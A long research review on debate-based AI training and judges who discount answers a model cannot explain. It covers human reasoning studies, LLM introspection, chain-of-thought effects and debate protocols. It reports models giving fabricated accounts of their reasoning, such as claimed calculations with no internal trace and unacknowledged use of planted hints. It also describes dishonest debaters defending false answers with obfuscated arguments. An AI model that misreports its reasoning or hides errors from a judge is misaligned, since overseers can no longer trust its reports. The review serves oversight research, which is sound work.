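Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, argue that people often settle a hard choice by looking for the option with the best reasons. In one example, people decide a custody case between two parents. One parent is average in every way. The other has a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% picked the second. When another group was asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% also picked the second. If people were just weighing the parents against each other, the two figures would total about 100%. There are more reasons both to award and to deny the second parent custody, and people find the reasons that fit the question they were asked.

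Adding an option nobody wants can also give people a reason to choose one of the others. When people could have either $6 or an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When the choice also included a plainly worse pen, 46% took the elegant one, apparently because it was now easy to explain why it was good. An earlier study by Simonson found that such effects are stronger among people who expect to justify their choice to others. This is the closest human parallel to the hospital's problem, because the options' merits are unchanged but one has become easier to defend, and that matters more when people expect someone to judge their choice.

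Having to justify a judgement can also improve it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments in which people expected to explain themselves. People think most self-critically when they know this before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how people reached their judgement than about the outcome, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending what they said.

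Even under good conditions, accountability mainly corrects careless errors, and it can make other errors worse. People who must explain a prediction may give weight to irrelevant facts because they feel obliged to use everything they were told, and they may prefer the option that is easiest to justify.

Argument-based training meets only some of these conditions. The judge can be well informed and can ask for reasoning. But a model trained against one judge for thousands of rounds learns what that judge accepts, so the judge's views do not stay unknown for long. A model that must state its answer and then defend it against attack is also like a person who has already committed to a view. Lerner and Tetlock's findings therefore suggest changing judges often and asking the model for the considerations on both sides before it settles on an answer. These measures may not work on models, since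 people conform partly to be liked, while a model conforms because training rewards it.

### Reasons for distrusting intuition

This would matter little if unexplained judgements were usually poor, and a good deal of evidence suggests that many are. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little insight into the causes of their own behaviour and often make up explanations. In their most famous experiment, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right and said it was better quality.

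Newell and Shanks doubt that the shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did. People usually examine such items from left to right, and someone who switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last will end up with the rightmost pair. That person is judging quality, and position matters only because it sets the order. One commentary published with Newell and Shanks' review adds that the experiment practically invited shoppers to make up reasons, because the pairs were identical and there was no good reason to find. Sher and Winkielman (2014), in another commentary, reply that the review understates the evidence for unconscious influences.

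Choice blindness is harder to explain away. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one. They then secretly swapped the contents and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again while explaining it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Many therefore gave reasons for choosing something they had turned down.

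A reason invented after the fact can still be a good one for a judge to rely on. A mathematician may find a proof long after guessing the theorem, and the proof is no worse for that. But reasons about taste or general impression are easy to invent and nobody can check them, so they should add little to the judge's confidence. The experiments with stockings and swapped jams are therefore evidence against trusting an explanation for its fluency, at least as much as against trusting an unexplained answer.

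Simple formulas pose a more serious challenge to intuition. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health and behaviour with predictions from a formula or table. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly better in only 6–16%. *Man versus model of man* (Goldberg, 1970) fitted a formula to the past diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. The formula was usually a little more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights every time. The clinicians therefore usually lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from any knowledge the formula missed.

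People trust a formula because it has predicted well, even though it comes with no explanation of why its weights are right. These results are therefore not evidence in favor of explanation. The hospital's model is more like the formula than the clinician, so the same evidence gives the doctor some reason to take diagnosis A seriously, provided that someone has tested the model on patients like this one.

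Kahneman and Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of the dispute over expert intuition, Kahneman studying its errors and Klein the skill of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast political events years ahead do not, however experienced they are. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure of a baseless intuition.

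One of their examples is close to diagnosis A. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could often tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers then discussed particular cases with the nurses in detail and listed the signs they had noticed, some of which were missing from the medical literature. In Collins's terms, this knowledge was relational. A hospital that had ignored the nurses until they could give reasons would have lost the early warnings and the chance to find out what the signs were.

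### When a judge should discount an unexplained answer

These findings predict that a judge who discounts unexplained answers will lose the most in areas where people learn from many examples and have few words for what they learned, such as recognizing faces, tastes and early signs of illness. The judge will lose little in arithmetic or law, where being unable to give reasons usually means something is wrong.

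The size of the discount should depend on how often an unexplained answer reflects real knowledge. Suppose the doctor knows that either A or B is correct, and that the textbook favours B. Suppose also, using invented figures, that A is right 70% of the time when the model's preference for A is well founded and 30% of the time when it is an unfounded hunch. If a share k of such preferences is well founded, the chance that A is right is 0.7k + 0.3(1 − k), or 0.3 + 0.4k. The doctor should therefore prefer A only if k is more than one half.

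Kahneman and Klein's conditions help estimate k. The hospital's archive gave the model long practice with clear feedback, so k may well be high if the new patient resembles those in the archive. If the patient has a new disease, or comes from a population that the archive hardly covers, the doctor has no such assurance and would be right to follow the textbook. A record of the model's past forecasts would be much better evidence than the model's own confidence.

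Without that record, the doctor can be right to choose B for this patient. But if the hospital also uses the doctor's verdict as a reward, it will collect fewer and fewer cases that would show whether the doctor was right to discount A.

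## What language models know but cannot explain

The neonatal nurses could recognise an infection before they could list its signs. A language model may be in a similar position, though it is less clear that a model knows anything. If it does, it may be unable to explain a correct answer. It may also give a false account of how it reached an answer, or get an answer wrong because it tried to reason in words. A judge directly penalises only the inability to explain, so much of the evidence about models and their explanations is only indirectly relevant to the hospital's problem.

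### When a network counts as knowing something

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't contain the rule in written form but has an internal structure that applies it. This falls between having explicit knowledge and merely giving answers that fit a rule. A program with "Paris is the capital of France" in its database has explicit knowledge, which anyone with access can read. A program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may give answers that fit the rule that cats have pointed ears, but the same answers may fit a rule about slit pupils equally well, so they don't show which rule the program uses.

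Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences do (semantic description). Inputs with the same meaning must pass through the same internal mechanism (causal systematicity). These inputs must also share a property that sends them to that mechanism (syntactic structure).

A network that completes sentences about landmarks might have one mechanism that produces "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised each sentence separately. Its answers could be identical in both cases, but the effects of an intervention would differ. Altering the shared mechanism would change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas altering one memorised sentence would change only the answer for that sentence.

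Davies thought neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern marks every input about coffee. Budding replies that language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in an internal space, and that this closeness is enough for the model to process them in the same way.

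The main evidence for a shared mechanism is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an early language model. After they changed one stored association, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model also gave the new answer to differently worded prompts, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread or disturbed other facts, and later researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have found where the fact is stored.

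Philosophers also dispute whether such a structure counts as knowledge, since a system might have it without the concepts or beliefs that knowledge usually requires. A judge rarely needs to settle this, because a structure that reliably produces right answers is useful whether or not it counts as knowledge.

A more important limitation is that "tacit" here describes how hard it is for an outsider to find the rule inside the system, not whether the system can state it. GPT-J, for example, can write that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Davies's conditions therefore help to show that a model has knowledge, but showing that the model can't express it takes other evidence. In the hospital case, researchers could apply the conditions by looking for a mechanism behind the model's preference for A. If they found one, and altering it changed the diagnosis for all similar patients, they would know that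 the model had generalised from the archive and had not just memorised a few cases. They would still need patients' outcomes to know whether the generalisation was accurate.

### A sum and its explanation

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own method involves adding 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, does this without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the total at around 92. A parallel path works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

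The technical account, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, suggests that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through whatever internal changes make its answers more accurate. The last-digit mechanism also comes close to satisfying Davies's main condition, because the model uses it in very different settings. For instance, it is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the mechanism for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

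A judge would not penalize the model for its false account of the sum, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that the answer is 95. A judge who checks it will accept a right answer for a good reason. An invented account does harm when it supports a wrong answer. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. A judge would see an orderly derivation whether the hint was right or wrong.

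Models also give such accounts outside arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which every example in the prompt listed the correct answer first. Models then tended to choose the first option, but usually gave other reasons. In other tests, models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them less than half the time in their written reasoning.

A model's explanation can also match the mechanism behind its answer. Researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Internal features linked to preeclampsia were active before the word had appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model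 suggested asking about appetite, which would point to a different illness. But this was a textbook case, so it resembles diagnosis B more than diagnosis A. In a less clear case involving the heart, the model gave equally tidy reasons for asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell whether those reasons had determined its choice.

Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and at the time researchers needed several hours to interpret what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words. Failing to find a mechanism is therefore weaker evidence than finding one and showing that altering it changes the model's answer.

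### Asking a model for its own rule

To test whether a model can describe how it makes decisions, researchers need to know the correct description. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore invented decision rules and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to follow them. The models had to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who was always choosing between flats. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights for features such as ceiling height and floor area. The models saw 50 of the character's choices but never the weights. They then made new choices and, in separate conversations, reported how heavily they weighed each feature.

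The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from common sense, since the weights were random, and the same models without the training scored only 0.10 and −0.01. When Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This additional training also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

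In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and followed them through training. Their results for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 are probably the clearest evidence that a language model can have knowledge it cannot explain.

| Point in training | Choices follow the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
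|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Early in training, the model made mostly correct choices but could barely report how it made them, although a complete report needed only five numbers. Its reports later became accurate without any training in reporting.

The change seems to depend on where the model stores what it has learned. A language model processes text in successive layers, and the later version of the model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. With a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers produced much more accurate reports than training the later layers too. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of a model that put knowledge into words can use it only if it is available early enough. If so, the early Qwen model is a case where an explanation exists but the model cannot yet produce it.

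More training does not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers trained all the layers of smaller Qwen3 models, the models learned to choose about as well as the largest version but never learned to report accurately. In two of them, reports and choices ended up negatively correlated. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model reported accurately without the delay seen in Qwen.

An accurate report would also give a judge only part of an argument. If the hospital's model could list the weight it gave to each test result, the doctor would know how it reached A, but not whether those weights predict the disease well. The experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers decided which weights were correct.

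Other tests of self-knowledge give mixed results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared the probabilities that 21 open models gave to sentences with their answers to questions about the same sentences. The models did well on both measures, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of similar models. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models, without reasoning aloud, predicted their own behaviour somewhat better on average than other models did. In one task, they had to name a particular word in a reply they had not yet written, and they were right between 38% and 60% of the time. This shows that the models have some knowledge of what they will do, but it does not show that they know why.

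Another kind of test adds the pattern for a concept directly to a model's activations and checks whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a limited form of introspective awareness in Claude models, based on such tests. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might notice only that something is unusual. They pushed four open models towards a concept by changing the wording of the prompt instead of editing the activations, and the models often still reported tampering. They could not run this test on the Claude models from the original experiment. They also re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that a simple classifier given only the input did just as well.

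Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett's experiment rules out guessing from the input, but they question whether the models examine their own decision process or recall a stored description of it. A judge can mostly ignore that question, because a stored description is just as useful if it is accurate. The bigger problem is that models' accounts are not reliably accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have special access to their own states on some but not all tasks, and not dependably. A doctor should therefore give little weight to a model's account of its own rule unless someone has tested that model's accounts against known rules.

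### When reasoning in words lowers accuracy

Developers often have models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes models worse at six kinds of task that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. One was Reber's artificial grammar task, in which the models saw 15 example strings before judging a new one. In another, they had to match a face to one of five pictures that all fitted the same verbal description. The table gives results for the four models that did both tasks.

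| Model | Grammar, direct answer | Grammar, with reasoning | Faces, direct answer | Faces, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |

Guessing would give 50% on the grammar task and 20% on the face task. The paper's most quoted figure, a loss of 36 points on the grammar task, comes from comparing o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with GPT-4o answering directly. The two models differ in more than whether they reason, so GPT-4o's loss of 23 points when it reasons is better evidence.

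In a third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated passes through the list, with feedback after each guess. One feature gave the right group for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed about three passes when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it needed more than twelve and got stuck at eight out of ten, apparently because it relied on the general rule and neglected the exceptions. The textbook could mislead the hospital's model in a similar way. But models told explicitly to match the licence plates did as well with reasoning as without it. Without that instruction, reasoning had led them to focus on the wrong feature, even though the plates were easy to put into words.

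Reasoning did no consistent harm on the other three tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53% to 94% on one set of statements and mostly helped models choose between flats with many features. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected harm. When they drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning, none had an average loss as large as the one they found. The losses on grammar and faces are real, but those tasks are not typical of what models do.

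All those models are now old, and results for current ones are more mixed. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on simple operations with letters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four worked examples and from 89.9% to 81.9% when it included one, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when it included none. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the four easiest tasks.

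Larni and colleagues also conclude that reasoning helps when a model has been trained for it, as DeepSeek-R1-32B was. Their evidence for this is weak, because that model still reasoned under the setting they label "non-thinking", which only stopped recording the reasoning separately. DeepSeek-R1-32B's high scores show that a model trained to reason can do these tasks well, but they don't show how well it would have done without reasoning.

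Qwen's errors raise a question similar to the one about whether describing a face harms people's memory of it or makes them more cautious. With four examples, reasoning lowered the share of real palindromes the model accepted from 91% to 77%, while the share of non-palindromes it rejected rose from almost all to all. The model may have become more reluctant to say yes without getting worse at telling palindromes from other strings, but it already rejected non-palindromes so reliably that these results can't settle the question. Either way, anyone can check a palindrome by reading it backwards, so this is not a loss of knowledge that is hard to put into words.

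Much of the evidence that models can reason too much has the same limitation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned for longer about what other people believe. Hard questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning also helped, which suggests that the reasoning caused some of the failures. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really meant but hurt on some physics questions where the model's first answer was right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews findings that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. This could be because errors build up from step to step or, as the paper favours, because the model's attention is limited, and neither explanation involves knowledge that the model can't express.

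Despite these losses, reasoning helps on many tasks. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that more reasoning generally improves performance, up to a point. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis that found the gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic problems. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), reasoning also helped models avoid tempting wrong answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that models choose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they reason, but sometimes ignore the probabilities altogether when they don't. A hospital that stopped its model from reasoning in order to protect the model's intuitions would probably lose more than it gained.

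A model's answers can also improve when it relies less on learned associations. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) measured how often models paired words according to social stereotypes, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias). With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while the scores of a Gemini and a Llama model hardly changed. Reasoning had no such effect on associations unrelated to social groups, so it does not seem to suppress everything a model has learned from its data. The test does not measure accuracy, but many people would prefer the answers given after reasoning.

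Reasoning can harm a diagnosis by changing p(A), the model's belief in diagnosis A, before a judge has seen anything. The articulation penalty can leave that belief intact and still make B the answer with the higher expected reward. Both would look like a switch from A to B. To tell them apart, researchers could compare the model's diagnoses with and without reasoning before any training on verdicts. If reasoning already lowers accuracy at that stage, the reward is not the cause. The hospital could avoid the harm from reasoning by having the model answer first and argue afterwards, but that would not remove the articulation penalty.

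### Concepts from a system without words

Some systems acquire knowledge without using words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or commentary. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activations for patterns that corresponded to concepts in its play. They kept concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be new to human chess. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that used these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time.

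The grandmasters learned from well-chosen examples rather than a verbal argument, so the experiment shows that people can pick up at least some knowledge that a system never put into words. This is encouraging for cases where no argument exists in human terms. A hospital could try something similar by collecting past cases where the patient had A although the textbook pointed to B, and showing them to the doctor until the doctor began to see what they had in common. The doctor would then be more likely to accept A when it is true, even if nobody could yet write down why.

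With only four players, ordinary practice might account for some of the improvement. Grandmasters are also unusually well prepared to learn a new idea in chess, and strong chess programs can check whether the idea works, while doctors have no such program to check an idea about a new patient. Searching for concepts also takes time, and a judge who must give a verdict before the search is done will still find the textbook's diagnosis easier to accept.

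## True answers that an honest debater cannot defend

The hospital example used an invented figure for the doctor's chance of accepting a true diagnosis. Theorists study this chance by treating debate as a game with fixed rules, called a protocol, and working out what the rules guarantee. As in prover-verifier games, the aims are completeness, meaning that an honest debater can defend a true answer whatever the opponent does, and soundness, meaning that nobody can defend a false one. The first result established both for a very wide range of questions, but it assumed debaters of unlimited ability. Later protocols drop that assumption, and all of them leave some true answers that an honest debater cannot defend.

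### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that has to finish quickly, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, the program can settle only the questions it can answer in that time. If a debater shows it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. If debaters can reply to each other over a number of rounds that grows with the length of the question, the program can judge every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go belongs to this class if the game has a suitable limit on the number of turns.

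Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about how many prime numbers there are below a very large number. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number, yet Alice cannot win unless her original total is right.

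But this works only if Bob knows which half contains the error. For numbers of a few hundred digits, he couldn't find out in any realistic amount of time using any known method of counting primes. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano hoped that models would not need unlimited computing power, because a model could use its internal concepts to locate an error even in an argument too long to write out. They concluded from debates between people that this was too optimistic.

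### Hiding an error from both debaters

In the physics debates, online workers at first judged poorly, apparently because some paid little attention or reasoned badly. To find careful judges who did not already know the answers, the team then kept only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. To prevent evasion, each side had to list its claims, the debate moved on to one disputed claim at a time, and the last dispute decided the winner. To stop debaters from changing what they said they had meant, the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. The debaters were people, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the debate up to that point answered instead. Debaters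 could also gain by overstating probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. For claims about probability, the team therefore replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule.

One tactic still worked after all these changes. To defend a false answer, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater then asserts both that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these statements must be false, but neither side knows which. When either statement is attacked, the debater defends it in the same way, and each repetition makes the error harder to find.

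Barnes and Christiano give an example in formal logic in which two rounds of debate produce four statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of statements, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and still only one error. In an obfuscated argument like this, the honest debater can be certain that the conclusion is false but can only guess where the mistake is.

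Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who reliably knew which one to attack could use that knowledge to factor RSA-2048, which is far harder than showing that factors exist. The honest debater can therefore only say that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

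A judge would probably not fall for this trick, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is easy and factoring is hard, so a failure to find an error in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates. Like dishonest arguments, honest ones could be long and could fail because of one bad step. Asking whether an argument reflected how the debater had reached the answer didn't help either, since an honest debater often has to replace an intuition with steps that the judge can follow. The judge also can't easily tell the arguments apart by checking steps, because nearly every step in the dishonest argument is correct too.

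Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics problems they were studying. That shows the tactic is available, but not how often it would succeed. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, and it was less clear that the tactic helped in free-form debates. Barnes later wrote in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that the general recipe might well fail under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised.

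### When a justified belief has no convincing argument

Long arguments are a problem even when nobody is trying to hide an error. Suppose a conclusion depends on 30 claims, about as many as in the half-written physics arguments, and the judge is 99% sure of each. If errors in the claims are independent, the judge should be only 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, sure of the conclusion. To be 90% sure of it, the judge would have to be about 99.65% sure of each claim. With 60 claims, 99% confidence in each gives only 55% confidence in the conclusion, and 90% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.82% confidence in each claim.

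Errors in real arguments are seldom independent. If each of the 30 claims has a 1% chance of being wrong, the judge should be 70% sure of the conclusion if the errors never occur together and 99% sure if they always do. The judge would need to know how the errors are related, which is hard to work out, and would need to assess each claim very precisely. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%.

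An expert who has solved hundreds of physics problems can be 90% sure of a conclusion by recognising which approach will work, without multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. A layperson lacks the expert's concepts, so the expert must rebuild the argument from simpler claims, and every extra claim adds some doubt. The expert's 90% confidence can therefore be fully justified even if the best available argument would make a careful layperson only 74% sure.

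A judge who accepts every long argument without a visible error will sometimes accept an obfuscated one, but rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting some true answers. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust a conclusion only when its supporting argument is short enough for a debater to work through in full. The questions that can be settled this way roughly correspond to the complexity class MA, which researchers believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

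In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit and reduce the judge's work. In the simplest version of their protocol, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a lawyer could judge a debate about a very long contract by reading a few sentences of it.

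But the debater still has to produce the full argument, in steps that a person could in principle check. A model that has learned to recognise diagnosis A without being able to justify it cannot do this.

### Estimating where an error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid both writing out the whole argument and having to locate a hidden error. They first published their protocol in 2025. A later version corrects a mistake in how the main theorem defined stability. One model, the prover, answers the question and argues for its answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate goes as follows:

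1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability that this claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the prover breaks it down in turn.
5. When a claim is simple enough, the judge decides directly whether it is true.

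In each round, the estimator's probability for a claim is compared with what its probabilities for the subclaims imply. The prover gains in proportion to the difference if it is in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it is in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the subclaims. The estimator's rewards are the opposite of the prover's.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, which the developers fix in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call its inverse, 1/ρ, the reward ratio. If ρ is 4, the stakes might be 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Rising stakes protect an honest prover from an estimator that lies for several rounds in a row. The estimator must eventually give an honest probability or face the judge's verdict, and the prover then gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

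Now suppose the prover lies by obfuscation. It supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and claims that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Claiming that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. The prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities with no more information than the estimator has, whereas in ordinary debate the honest side had to find the false subclaim.

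Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only limited additional computation and whose probabilities the prover cannot reliably tell from the truth. This computation can still be large, because their upper bound includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that the estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers, so whether training would find such an estimator needs to be tested by experiment.

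### Why an honest argument has to be stable

The estimator's defence against an obfuscated argument also works against an honest one. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the prover's claim follows from them. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so it again gives each a 90% chance of being true. Together its estimates imply that the prover's claim is certainly false, but each estimate is off by only ten percentage points.

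The honest prover can challenge the 90% estimate for any subclaim as too low, but this exposes an error of only 0.1. If the estimator does the same in the next two rounds, the errors shrink to 0.01 and then 0.001. With ρ at 4, the stakes rise only 64-fold over the same three rounds, so the honest prover earns almost nothing, much like the dishonest one. The two debates look alike to the judge, who sees ten plausible subclaims and an estimate that one of them is probably wrong.

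Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts have a limited effect on its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. An argument that needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of about 4 when two thirds of them are true.

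Developers could set ρ to 10 and allow less stable arguments that need all ten subclaims. But the difference in reward between telling the truth and lying would shrink. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. For three rounds, that means about 1,000 debates if ρ is 10, compared with 64 if ρ is 4.

An honest prover needs only one stable argument, and Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims. The prover can then rely on a majority of the evidence, so a few errors do not matter. But the judge needs a reason to believe that the evidence is independent. Five abnormal test results are much weaker evidence for a diagnosis if they all come from one contaminated blood sample.

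The rules reject a prover that has only unstable arguments, even if its answer is true and it can answer every subclaim correctly. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest prover that offers an unstable argument still gains nothing on average from lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting true answers in such cases as erring on the side of safety, and they think people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right.

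### What prover-estimator debate leaves unsolved

In the comments on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from the original physics debates, which had always been a problem of completeness. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is difficult to do this without also ignoring honest arguments of the same kind. Barnes also noted that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

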